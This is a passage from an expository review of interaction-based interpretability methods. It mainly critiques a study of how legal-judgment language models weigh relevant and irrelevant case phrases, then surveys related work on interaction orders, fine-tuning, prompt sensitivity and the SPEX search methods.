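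Noise in the input also affects high orders more. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, consider an interaction of size U whose inputs receive random disturbances with standard deviation σ, where τ is the distance between an input and its baseline value. In the simplest case, the variance of the interaction is

$$U^2\left[\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{|S|}-1\right]$$

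They describe this growth as exponential, although for small disturbances the formula is close to U²|S|σ²/τ², which grows only linearly with the order. Their measurements on small image and tabular networks did show roughly exponential growth. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) found that high-order interactions were less stable even though the ratio of noise to signal in their inputs was about the same as for low-order ones.

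Ren, Deng and colleagues derive from this instability that a network with uncertain weights will tend to learn fewer high-order interactions. They stress that this need not make the network weaker, because high-order patterns tend to generalise poorly to new inputs and are easier for an attacker to exploit. A low-order distribution can therefore be a sign of robust learning.

### Phrase boundaries and fixed text

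Order is a count of phrases, so it depends on how the researcher divides the text. Chen, Lou and colleagues use the sentence "It is raining cats and dogs!" as an example. Recognising the idiom is an interaction of order four if "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" are separate phrases, but of order one if the whole idiom is a single phrase. The model does the same thing in both cases, and neither number has much to do with reasoning.

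The legal study uses phrases of different sizes as its units. In the assault case, "hit" and "with a shovel" are separate phrases. In an example from the annotation guide, "Andy stabbed Bob with a knife" is a single phrase, so a model that combined the attacker, act, victim and weapon would produce an interaction of order one.

Merging phrases can lower an interaction's order but never raise it. In the robbery example from the previous section, "threatened", "took the phone" and "with a knife" had total effects of 2 at order one, 1 at order two and 1 at order three. If "threatened" and "with a knife" are merged into one phrase, the totals become 2 at order one and 2 at order two, because the effect that involved all three phrases now involves only two.

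Text that the researcher never masks can also lower the orders, as it would with unmasked names in the assault case. Chen and colleagues choose ten informative phrases in each case, check that masking all of them would substantially change the judgment, and keep the rest as a constant background. If B is the set of background phrases, the measured interaction of a group S is

$$I_{\text{measured}}(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq B} I(S\cup L)$$

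Here I refers to the interactions the researcher would find if they also masked the background phrases. A pattern that needs two chosen phrases and four background phrases therefore appears at order two.

### Baseline values and unnatural inputs

A poorly chosen baseline value can turn one high-order pattern into several patterns of lower order, as Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show with the function

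$$f(x_p,x_q)=w\,(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$$

at the point where x_p is 3 and x_q is 4. The right baselines are 2 and 3, because either one makes the product zero. With these, the function is a single interaction of order two with an effect of w. With a baseline of 1 for both inputs, the split gives a constant of 2w, single effects of −4w and −3w, and a pair effect of 6w. The parts still add up to w, but most of the description is spurious. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that m wrong baselines can turn a product of this kind into as many as 2^m patterns, and the additional ones all have lower orders than the original.

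They therefore train the baselines to make low-order effects as small as possible. On 100 artificial functions with known answers, this training recovered about 98% of the correct baselines. The legal study cites the same work for its baselines. If its training also penalised low-order effects, its low-order finding is more credible, because the training worked against that result.

A more basic objection is that masked prompts are unlike any text the model learned from. Of the 1,024 versions of a ten-phrase case, only eleven have fewer than two masked phrases, and the average version has five. AND effects of order one are computed from versions in which at most one phrase is visible. A careful lawyer who could see only "bit" would also lean towards assault. The effect of "bit" shows what the model does with a single clue, which is weak evidence that it would rely on one clue when given the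 whole case.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues tested how well common masks remove information from images. They masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits and 20 small colour photographs and measured the remaining interaction strength, relative to the original image and after subtracting the level found in random noise. A perfect mask of the whole image would leave nothing. Masking with zeros left 1.17 for the digits, more than the originals contained, and 0.66 for the photographs. Their trained baselines left 0.22 and 0.12. The common masks either failed to remove old patterns or created new ones. The test covered only image networks, so it doesn't establish how well trained baselines work for language.

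Ren, Zhou and colleagues defend masking by arguing that an input that looks unnatural to people need not trigger odd patterns in the network. In their view, a mask only has to remove the existing interactions without adding new ones. In support, they report that images of white noise triggered far fewer salient interactions than normal images did. Chen and colleagues point out that masking is standard in explanation research, including in well-known methods such as LIME and SHAP, and that ten to twelve phrases are usually enough.

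The appeal to standard practice doesn't answer the objection, since a whole field can share a flaw. The short lists of interactions are a better defence. If masking made the model's scores erratic, no short list would fit them well. A short list that does fit well therefore suggests that the model responds to masked prompts in an orderly way, though some of the order may come from the sparse fit. The model may still handle complete sentences differently.

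### The order that the correct rule requires

Suppose burglary has three elements: the defendant entered a building, had no permission to be there and intended to steal. A case description has one phrase for each element and seven about irrelevant details, such as the weather and the neighbours. If a masked element counts as absent, a correct judge's verdict has only one interaction, of order three. A model with large interactions of order eight would wrongly be letting irrelevant phrases affect its verdict.

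However, a masked phrase is missing information, and a sensible judge may not treat it as a denial. Suppose the judge gives each hidden element a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, and is 99% sure of guilt when all three elements are visible.

| Visible elements | Probability of guilt | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | −1.95 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

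On the log-odds scale, this judge has a total effect of 2.54 at order one, 0.75 at order two and 3.25 at order three. Half of the effect comes from single phrases and pairs, although the judge applies a three-part rule without error. On the log-probability scale, nearly all of the effect is at order one, because each revealed element roughly doubles the probability.

An order distribution therefore shows a deficit only when compared with the orders a correct judge would have for the same case, phrases and score. For burglary, having no effect at order three would be a deficit, but having none at order eight would not. Other charges require less. If a bite is enough for assault, a correct judge could have a large order-one effect for "bit", and further evidence of an attack might add little.

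Researchers who study interactions treat both low and high orders as suspicious. Chen and colleagues interpret low orders in legal judgments as a sign of heuristics, but in the same paper they describe high-order interactions as often specific to one model and poor at generalising. Both criticisms can be fair, but only for tasks whose required order is known. Chen, Lou and colleagues were more cautious in 2024, when they listed distinguishing logical reasoning among the unsolved problems in interaction research.

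In the legal study, experts chose simple, uncontroversial cases and marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden for the charge. This provides part of what such a comparison needs, but the experts did not specify which relevant phrases a correct judgment must combine. The study therefore has no required order for judging whether the measured orders are too low.

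## The legal-judgment study that found a preference for low-order patterns

Chen and colleagues studied whether models that name the right crime do so for the right reasons. They measured interactions on cases from five legal datasets and had people with legal training mark which phrases should matter. Most of the paper is about these reasons. The main text discusses the preference for low-order interactions and the conclusion about long-chain reasoning only in one sentence of the introduction and a short passage of the results.

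### Models, cases and annotators

Two of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, are general-purpose. DeepSeek made the second by training a Qwen model to imitate the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. The other two specialise in law. SaulLM-7B-Instruct was trained on English legal texts and BAI-Law-13B on Chinese ones. All four are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

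The English datasets are a set of European Court of Human Rights cases from the LexGLUE benchmark and a crime dataset from LegalBench. The Chinese ones are CAIL2018, LeCaRD and LEVEN. Chen and colleagues ran both general models on all five datasets, SaulLM on the English ones and BAI-Law on the Chinese ones, which makes fifteen combinations of model and dataset.

The researchers drew 100 cases at random for each task, and two lawyers with more than ten years of practice chose ten informative phrases from each case. According to *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, scoring all 1,024 masked versions of one case with a 14-billion-parameter model takes 4 to 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics chip.

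Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases into three groups by majority vote. Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the charge. Irrelevant phrases give other circumstances, such as the date or somebody's mood. Forbidden phrases would mislead, usually because they describe what another person did. The annotators had two to twelve years of legal experience, and three had been criminal trial judges for more than eight years. In the three cases for which Chen and colleagues print the votes, at least 13 of the 16 annotators agreed on every phrase.

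The annotators had a narrow idea of a direct reason, though, and may have applied it inconsistently. In one fraud case, Andy tricks Bob out of money "by falsely promising" to help him get a bank loan. The paper lists the effect of that phrase as unreliable, so the annotators evidently marked it as irrelevant, even though deception is what makes the act fraud. In another fraud case, "falsely claimed" counts as relevant. The bank-loan case has some of the paper's lowest reliability scores, and labeling this one phrase as relevant would raise them.

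### How the study separates reliable from unreliable effects

An AND effect counts as reliable if its group contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. Otherwise the whole effect is unreliable. OR effects need a different rule because any phrase in the group can produce the effect alone. Chen and colleagues divide an OR effect equally among its phrases and count the portions of the relevant phrases as reliable:

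$$R_{\mathrm{OR}}(S)=\frac{\text{number of relevant phrases in } S}{|S|}\; I_{\mathrm{OR}}(S)$$

In the second fraud case, for example, one OR interaction joins six phrases and has an effect of 1.56. Two of the six are relevant ("falsely claimed" and "defrauded him of"), so 0.52 of the effect is reliable and 1.04 is unreliable.

The reliable share of a case is the total absolute size of its reliable effects divided by the total absolute size of all its salient effects. A share of 40% means that reliable effects make up 40% of the total size, not that 40% of the interactions are reliable. Because the measure ignores sign, an effect can be reliable and still push the model away from the right answer. For example, in a case where Andy punched Bob, who later died, the relevant phrase about the death lowered one legal model's score for its own correct answer by 0.39, but the effect still counts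 as reliable.

The reliable share also depends heavily on how many phrases carry each label. Suppose a case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases. Only 60 of the 1,023 possible AND groups contain a relevant phrase and no forbidden one, so if the AND effects were spread evenly over all groups, about 6% of the effect would be reliable. If a case instead has three relevant phrases, seven irrelevant ones and no forbidden ones, 896 of the 1,023 groups meet this condition, and the same even spread gives 88%. Chen and colleagues report no chance level of this kind, which makes it hard to compare reliable shares between cases or to interpret a share of 50%.

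### Andy's bite and Bob's shovel

The first of these label counts is for the assault case. The full version adds that Andy and Bob, both defendants, deceived Charlie one morning and that the three argued. Andy then chased Charlie with an axe and bit him. The relevant phrases for Andy's charge are "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured". The four phrases about Bob's attack with the shovel and Charlie's death are forbidden. SaulLM correctly answers "assault".

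| Phrases | Label | Effect on SaulLM's score for "assault" |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | relevant | +0.47 |
| "bit" | relevant | +0.33 |
| "bit" or "slightly injured" (OR) | relevant | +0.10 |
| "death" | forbidden | −1.04 |
| "with a shovel" | forbidden | +0.93 |
| "injuring" | forbidden | +0.19 |

If the answer is a single token, an effect of +0.93 multiplies its odds by about 2.5, and an effect of −1.04 divides them by about 2.8. The two largest effects in the table come from things that Bob did. BAI-Law, which read the case in Chinese and correctly answered "intentional injury", shows a similar pattern, with +0.33 for "slightly injured", +0.17 for "bit" and −0.43 for "death". SaulLM's reliable share is 41.5%, and BAI-Law's is 44.5%. A model that gave each of the ten phrases the same weight and never combined them would have a share of 40%.

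Chen and colleagues conclude that SaulLM tends to memorise which weapons go with which charges instead of working out who did what. The design supports this conclusion in one respect, because the names stay visible in every masked version. The text therefore always connects the shovel with Bob, and a model that kept track of the people could have used that connection.

But the effects of single phrases are weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than they seem. Suppose a careful reader sees the case with all ten phrases hidden except "with a shovel". The reader knows only that the defendants, Andy and Bob, each did something to Charlie, and that Bob did it with a shovel. The shovel suggests a violent fight, so the reader would reasonably think it more likely that Andy's hidden act was an assault. Once "bit" is also visible, the shovel adds little information about Andy, and a negative interaction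 between the two phrases cancels the earlier increase. Both effects count as unreliable because they involve a forbidden phrase, even though this reader judges the complete case correctly.

The effects in the table also largely offset one another. "Death", "with a shovel" and "injuring" add 2.16 to the total size of the unreliable effects, but their sum is only +0.08, so together they barely change the score for "assault" in the complete case. In a similar case where Bob used a shovel and Charlie survived, the effects might not offset one another, so the reliance on Bob's weapon could still matter.

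There is a simpler way to measure how much Bob's acts influence the verdict on Andy. Let N be all ten phrases and F the forbidden ones. Then

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus F)=\sum_{S\cap F\neq\varnothing} I_{\mathrm{AND}}(S)+\sum_{S\subseteq F} I_{\mathrm{OR}}(S)$$

The left side is the score for the complete case minus the score with Bob's four phrases hidden. It requires two runs of the model instead of 1,024, and it doesn't depend on how the score is divided into AND and OR effects. Chen and colleagues had both scores for every case but did not report the difference. A large difference would be much stronger evidence of confusion between the two men than the reliable share is.

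The forbidden label is also open to question, because many legal systems can hold people who attack a victim together responsible for each other's acts, and the case introduces Andy and Bob as partners in deceiving Charlie. Three of the sixteen annotators marked "hit" as relevant to Andy's charge, and one marked "death". The majority's reading is reasonable, but before disregarding Charlie's death, a court would probably want to know whether the two men had planned the attack.

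### The judge, the volunteer and the programmer

In another case, the victim, Andy, is walking home alone from work late on a Wednesday night when two men follow him on a dark road and rob him at knifepoint. Chen and colleagues asked SaulLM what crime the men committed, changing only Andy's occupation.

| Andy's occupation | SaulLM's answer | Reliable share of the score for "robbery" |
|---|---|---|
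| judge | Robbery | 81.4% |
| lawyer | Robbery | 82.6% |
| policeman | Robbery | 84.2% |
| programmer | Not mentioned | 82.9% |
| volunteer | Not mentioned | 84.0% |

The men's crime doesn't depend on Andy's job, so the change from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned" is a mistake. It is also the most direct evidence in the paper, because anyone can check it without a theory of interactions, by swapping the word and reading the answer. BAI-Law's answer was "robbery" for all five occupations, so the two legal models don't share this mistake.

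The interactions explain the mistake less well. Chen and colleagues attribute it to effects that involve the occupation, pointing to a group made up of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", whose effect falls from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer. For the programmer, however, that group's effect is again 0.22, and the effect of the occupation by itself is 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the judge. SaulLM still answers "Not mentioned" for the programmer, so a drop in these two effects did not cause that answer.

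One difficulty is that Chen and colleagues decomposed only the score for "robbery", so that the versions would be comparable. The model's answer depends on how that score compares with the scores for competing answers, so a rise in the score for "Not mentioned" could change the answer while the score for "robbery" stayed the same. Decomposing the difference between the two scores would test this.

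The reliable share is higher for the volunteer, where the answer is wrong, than for the judge, where it is right, so it does not reveal the mistake. The three-phrase group even counts as reliable under the rule, because "belongings" is relevant and an AND group may contain any number of irrelevant phrases. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest adding the reliable share to a model's training reward. In this case, such a reward would have favoured the volunteer version over the judge version.

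The study's other occupation cases are milder. When Andy steals a package from a postal warehouse, changing his occupation from lawyer to programmer shifts SaulLM's answer from "larceny" to "theft", which are much the same crime. BAI-Law gives the same answer whether a man who strikes another with a pickaxe is a miner or a former thief.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether emotional wording affects the score. Both legal models have a reliable share of about 77% in the case of the punch that left Bob in a coma. "Threw a punch" has an effect of +0.79 on SaulLM's score for "assault", and "dissatisfaction" has an effect of +0.30. The annotators unanimously marked "dissatisfaction" as irrelevant because a mood only explains why somebody acted. But the mood could help a reader decide whether the punch was deliberate, so a small positive effect need not be an error.

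### Results across the datasets

On average across the cases, more than half of the effect was unreliable, for both legal and general models. The reliable share varied widely, however. It ranged from 32.6% to 87.1% in the cases with emotional wording that Chen and colleagues discuss in their appendix, from 31.9% to 67.8% in the cases where a model might confuse two people, and from 30.1% to 63.7% in the additional occupation cases.

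Cancellation was high almost everywhere. The table gives the percentage of the total effect that positive and negative interactions offset.

| Model | LexGLUE | LegalBench | CAIL2018 | LeCaRD | LEVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 98.25 | 75.31 | 78.00 | 78.70 | 78.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 96.18 | 83.10 | 82.46 | 65.58 | 77.58 |
| SaulLM | 29.97 | 76.60 | | | |
| BAI-Law | | | 62.67 | 85.38 | 83.72 |

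Chen and colleagues take the cancellation as a sign of "inherent ambiguity" in the models' judgments and suggest that the offsetting effects are often noise. A good judge would also show some offsetting, since most cases contain facts that point in different directions. For instance, a death should count against a charge of mere assault, while a slight injury should count in favour of it. Figures of 96% and 98% are harder to defend in this way, because less than a twentieth of the effect remains after offsetting.

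The exception is SaulLM on the human rights cases, at 29.97%. The two general models have their highest cancellation on this dataset, so the cases alone can't be the cause. SaulLM's training text included European law, which might have helped it interpret these cases, but Chen and colleagues do not discuss the figure or test that explanation.

Chen and colleagues show order distributions for only four of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset (Qwen on LegalBench and CAIL2018, and DeepSeek on LeCaRD and LEVEN). All four are strongly skewed towards low orders. The results are shown as bar charts, and they don't give figures in the text for how much of the effect falls at each order. For SaulLM and BAI-Law, the two models built for legal work, the paper has order charts only for individual cases.

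The preference for low-order patterns is an average over cases, and some of those individual cases contain large high-order effects. In the fraud case with "falsely claimed", where Andy told Bob that he could clear his criminal record, a six-phrase OR interaction has an effect of 1.56, compared with 1.19 for the strongest single phrase in the same model. Because this is an OR interaction, it reflects phrases that can stand in for one another rather than a model that combines six facts. In the two versions of the pickaxe case, an interaction of order six contributes −0.62 and −0.75 to the unreliable effects, close to the size of the strongest single phrase.

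Chen and colleagues add that the preference for low orders remains when they count only reliable interactions. The reliability rule itself affects the orders, so this is weaker support than it seems. In the assault case, 4 of the 10 single phrases can form a reliable AND effect, but only 14 of the 45 pairs, 20 of the 120 triples and no group of more than six phrases can. This filter would shift any distribution towards low orders. In a case without forbidden phrases, the rule favours larger groups instead. The result for reliable interactions therefore depends partly on how many cases of each kind the sample contained.

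### Why the study does not test long-chain reasoning

The prompt that Chen and colleagues print for the CAIL2018 cases asks for a one-word answer, which leaves a model no room to write any steps. This is an odd way to examine DeepSeek-R1-Distill in particular, because DeepSeek trained that model to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. Its low orders on one-word answers show what it does when it has to answer at once, but not whether the text it would normally write contributes anything.

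The paper doesn't give the prompts for the other datasets, but they can't all have been the same. "What crime did the defendant commit?" would make no sense for cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether a state has violated somebody's rights. A researcher could ask that question about the criminal cases in LeCaRD and LEVEN, although LeCaRD is a dataset for finding similar cases and LEVEN is one for detecting events. The paper's description of its experiments doesn't mention written reasoning.

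Researchers could also measure interactions when the model writes out its reasoning, but this would be difficult. If the model wrote its steps once and researchers then masked phrases in the case, the steps would still mention the masked facts, and the masking would have little effect. They would have to mask the facts in the steps too, or have the model write new steps for each of the 1,024 versions. New steps would vary between runs of the same version, so each score would have to be an average over several runs. The method already takes minutes per case when the model answers immediately, and the extra writing and repeated runs would take much longer. An experiment with five phrases would need only 32 versions and could at least show whether the order distribution changes when a model writes before it answers.

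There is some reason to expect a difference, because asking a model for written steps can change its answers. In *Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), doing so raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini on legal tasks from 83.2% to 94.5%. The reasoning can still be flawed, however. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* found that the legal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on human rights cases was far from ideal.

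The choice of cases also limits what can be inferred from low orders. The legal experts chose simple cases so that the labels would be clear and the researchers could compare models trained on different countries' laws. For CAIL2018, the researchers then condensed each case to the most informative details, such as the time, place, people and events. The judgment in such cases often depends on one or two facts. Chen and colleagues did not ask lawyers to judge the masked versions, so there is no human order distribution to compare with the models'.

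The researchers added wording that should not matter, such as emotional phrases and occupations, to some cases to see whether the models would use it. This is a fair way to look for a weakness, but it makes the reliable share a poor estimate of how the same models behave on ordinary case files, because a file with no emotional language gives them fewer opportunities to rely on irrelevant wording.

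Chen and colleagues analysed only cases that the models judged correctly, which suits their aim of showing that correct answers can have bad reasons behind them. But this meant they could not check whether a low reliable share, or a low order, goes with wrong answers. The measure would be far more convincing if the cases with low shares were the ones where a model fails after a small change of wording. Other researchers would find this hard to test with the original materials because, according to the checklist in *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition*, the project's funding did not allow the release of the code.

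The evidence that the models relied on bad reasons doesn't depend on the conclusion about long chains of reasoning. A robbery victim's job changed SaulLM's answer, and in several cases another person's acts or somebody's mood increased the legal models' confidence in their immediate answers. It is still unclear how much these cues matter in a complete, unmasked case, but a court would have good reason to worry about any of them.

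This is also closer to the aim of the study, which Chen and colleagues call a risk warning. They write that they can't cover all legal cases and want to give enough examples to alert other researchers to the problem. They don't offer a benchmark because, they argue, current models rely on so many faulty patterns that ranking them would mean little. In the abstract, they write that many of the patterns behind correct judgments "may represent misleading or irrelevant logic", and they don't mention long-chain reasoning there. A few clear examples are enough to support such a warning, but a claim about long-chain reasoning would need an experiment that gave the models room to produce long chains.

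## Interaction orders in other models, tasks and stages of training

The legal study's evidence for a low-order preference across whole datasets consists of four bar charts from two small models. Other researchers have since measured orders in models that predict words in financial and encyclopaedic text, in networks that classify photographs, and in models at different stages of training. These measurements also tend to show a low-order preference, though some of the methods make that result more likely. The researchers' interpretations of it differ considerably from the legal study's.

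Much of this work comes from the same research programme. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-wrote the legal study and the 2026 papers on shared interactions, generalisation and fine-tuning described below. The work on long inputs comes from a separate group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley.

### Interactions that different models share

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared 15 open models, from BERT and other early language models to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. They took prompts from a set of financial tasks and from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text, and randomly chose ten meaningful words to mask in each prompt. For every pair of models, they picked a next token that both models ranked highly, then split each model's log-odds for that token into AND and OR interactions. In one prompt, for example, the words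 "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to the score for "variation".

An interaction counts as shared if it has the same type and sign in both models. For each predicted token, the models shared 2 to 22 interactions and had 58 to 78 that they did not share. The shared interactions were stronger on average, mostly raised the score, and had lower orders. The unshared ones reached higher orders and largely cancelled each other out.

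Lou and colleagues also estimate how much of the output score comes from shared interactions. They total the shared and unshared effects separately, then divide the absolute value of the shared total by the sum of both totals' absolute values. The result was between 61% and 77% among the newer models, and lower for pairs that included BERT or another older model.

This measure makes the models look more alike than their lists of interactions do, because positive and negative effects offset each other before the comparison. Suppose the shared effects are all positive and sum to 3, while the unshared effects are +5 and −4. The shared part is then 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, although unshared interactions make up 9 of the 12 units of effect when signs are ignored.

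The finding about orders has a different problem. Models are more likely to share interactions between fewer words by chance. Ten words form 10 single-word groups but 252 groups of five. If two models each had 8 of the single-word interactions and 20 of the five-word ones, chosen at random and with random signs, they would share about 40% of their single-word interactions and 4% of their five-word ones. The definition of a shared interaction doesn't correct for this, so some of the difference between orders would appear even if the models had nothing in common.

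Measurement noise falls mostly at middle and high orders, so it could add to the difference. It would also vary from model to model and cancel out, much as the unshared interactions do. Lou and colleagues describe these interactions as noise-like, and if they are noise, their high orders are weak evidence of how the models combine words.

The split adds uncertainty, because separate searches can find different interactions even in the same model. This can make two models look less alike than they are, while a joint search that favours common interactions would make them look more alike than they are.

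Zhang, Ren and Lou compared two more pairs of language models, each with a general model and a DeepSeek model trained on R1's outputs. First- and second-order effects again had the highest shared proportions. The researchers drew no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten, where interactions were extremely rare.

There is fairly good evidence that current open models respond similarly to single words and short phrases, since the same result appears across model families. But this evidence covers one predicted token at a time, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions they measure may not fully capture multi-step reasoning. They also tested no large or closed models.

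### How well interactions of each order generalise

The most specific figures on generalisation come from image classifiers. Zhang, Ren and Lou split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, into two halves and trained a separate copy of VGG-16, an older image-recognition network, on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if the second network also had it.

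More than 70% of the first-order effect was generalisable, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. Positive effects were more generalisable than negative ones (42.7% compared with 31.6%).

Neither network processes language, so the figures can't be applied to legal judgments. The figures also measure agreement between two networks rather than accuracy on new images. Agreement and accuracy usually go together, because a quirk of one half of the data is unlikely to recur in the other. But if both halves contain the same misleading regularity, such as boats that always appear on blue water, both networks will learn it and it will count as generalisable.

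Some of the sixth-order agreement could also be accidental, but chance would produce much less than the observed figure. Ten image regions form 210 groups of six. Two networks with 20 randomly chosen groups each would agree on about a tenth of them, or a twentieth if the signs also had to match. The observed agreement covers nearly a third of the effect, so some sixth-order interactions seem to reflect real regularities in the photographs, even though a smaller share of them generalises.

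### What happens during training

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2022) found the same difficulty with middle orders that *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* later reported. Both papers use "order" to mean the size of the visible context, so neither shows whether networks prefer small groups.

Later work used "order" to mean group size. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), Ren, Zhang and colleagues gave a mathematical account of training in two phases. A network with random starting weights has many interactions of middle and high order, which training suppresses in the first phase. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of gradually increasing order and eventually starts to overfit, learning details of its training examples that don't help with new ones.

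Zhang, Ren and Lou observed these two phases in VGG-16. They trained the network for 256 passes through Tiny-ImageNet and tracked its interactions on 200 images. Early in training, middle- and high-order interactions weakened and low-order ones grew stronger. After eight passes, most of the effect was at orders one and two. Middle- and high-order interactions then grew again as the network overfitted.

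High-order interactions may come from normal learning as well as from overfitting. In *A Distributional Simplicity Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace and colleagues followed what a transformer learns during training, using copies of a text dataset that preserve the statistical dependencies among tokens only up to a chosen order. The model learned low-order dependencies first. Its error on these eventually levelled off, but it went on learning higher-order ones.

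Those orders describe dependencies in a whole body of text rather than effects on one answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the orders in the legal study. Still, language contains useful patterns that involve many words, and transformers learn some of them, though later than simple patterns.

### What fine-tuning removes and adds

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked interactions during this stage in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Four learned to label emotions in short texts, and two of those also trained on a legal-reasoning dataset. The fifth trained on general instructions. All five had already gone through instruction training, and the researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters.

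The interactions fell into three groups: those that disappeared during fine-tuning, those that were present throughout, and those that were new. The interactions that disappeared were mostly high-order, almost completely cancelled each other out, and hardly ever occurred in a second language model used for comparison. Those that stayed were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their total effect also occurred in the second model.

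Nearly all the removal happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. After that, many new high-order interactions appeared, whose effects again mostly cancelled out, while the gap between the model's error on training and test examples widened. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, does so quickly, and should often stop early.

The contrast between the groups comes partly from how they are defined. An interaction counts as preserved only if it is present at every point the researchers check. One that drops below the threshold once and then returns counts as new, even if the model had it before fine-tuning. Weak interactions near the threshold are the most likely to drop out, and noise affects high orders more, so the preserved group would tend to contain strong, low-order interactions in any case.

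Zhang, Cheng and colleagues support their conclusion with a second test, predicting the target token from only one group of interactions at a time. The preserved interactions gave lower error than the removed ones. However, this result is not fully independent of the cancellation already found. If the removed effects cancel to a score of about 0, the predicted probability is always about 0.5, whatever the text, which makes the prediction poor.

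The link with overfitting is more persuasive, because the error on test examples doesn't depend on how the researchers split the score. Memorisation might also produce high-order interactions. Someone who has memorised the answers to exam questions may recognise a question only when every word is in its usual place. The resulting AND interaction would involve all the words, although the person has done no reasoning.

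### Small changes to the prompt

If an interaction reflects something a model has learned about a question, it shouldn't depend on whether the prompt says "Answers" or "ANSWERS". Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested this on 50 open models with multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. They placed each question in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They masked words in the question and the options but not in the template.

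For each interaction that was salient in at least one of two templates, the score is the change in its effect between the templates divided by the average of its two absolute sizes. A score of 0 means no change, and an interaction that changes sign always scores 2, the maximum. The averages ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest average is large, since it would correspond to effects growing or shrinking about 4.5-fold if every interaction kept its sign.

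When changing the template changed a model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so a model can give the same answer in two templates while its response to masked versions of the question changes considerably.

Qin and colleagues divided the interactions into thirds by order, relative to the number of words in the question and options. Those in the lowest third were the most stable, and those in the highest third the least. Interactions were more stable in models that were larger, had instruction training or had a dense design, and when the prompt included worked examples. A dense model uses every part of the network to process each token, whereas a mixture of experts uses only some parts. All four factors mainly stabilised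 the low orders and had little effect on the high ones.

This complements the fine-tuning results. Fine-tuning may remove many high-order interactions without making the remaining ones more stable.

Because the measure is relative, it penalises weak interactions. A drop from 0.82 to 0.72 scores 0.13, while an equal drop from 0.12 to 0.02 scores 1.43. If high-order interactions are weaker on average, they will look less stable for that reason alone. Qin and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with different salience thresholds and with paraphrased and reordered instructions. These checks make the ranking more credible, but they don't separate the effect of an interaction's order from the effect of its strength.

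One of their examples shows why an interaction can be stable without reflecting good reasoning. The question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs, and the answer is dogs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moves the model from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs", which only identifies the topic, barely changes, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which combines the words needed to answer the question, falls from 0.52 to −0.06.

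The question and its options have 13 words, so this group of four is in the lowest third under Qin and colleagues' definition. The "low-order" interactions in their results can therefore include the kind of combination that the word "heuristic" seems to exclude.

### How SPEX and ProxySPEX search long inputs

Most of these studies can only handle about ten words because they score every masked version of a prompt. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to handle about 1,000 inputs by searching for a short list of important Fourier terms.

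The search uses ideas from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a signal with errors in it. SPEX first runs the model on a carefully chosen set of masked prompts. A small Fourier transform of the scores then sorts all possible terms into 256 bins and gives the sum of the terms in each bin. Since most terms are close to zero, many bins contain only one large term.

SPEX finds out which words belong to that term by repeating the measurements with certain words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. The term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the switched words. After enough switches, the pattern of sign changes identifies the words, and the error-correcting code lets the algorithm recover them even if some signs are measured incorrectly.

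SPEX sorts the terms into bins in three ways. Once it identifies a term, it subtracts that term from its bin in all three sortings. This may leave another term alone in its bin, and the process repeats. For about 1,000 inputs, this takes roughly 43,000 runs of the model, whereas scoring every masked version would take 2^1000.

Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX, a method that needs about a tenth as many runs. They score randomly masked prompts and train boosted decision trees, a standard statistical model, to predict the scores. They then convert the trees into Fourier terms and keep the largest. In tests on film reviews and image captions, about 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full list.

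Decision trees suit this task because they build larger groups of words from smaller ones, splitting first on one word and then on another. In the same two tests, when a term was among the largest, on average more than 80% of the terms formed by removing one of its words were also among the largest.

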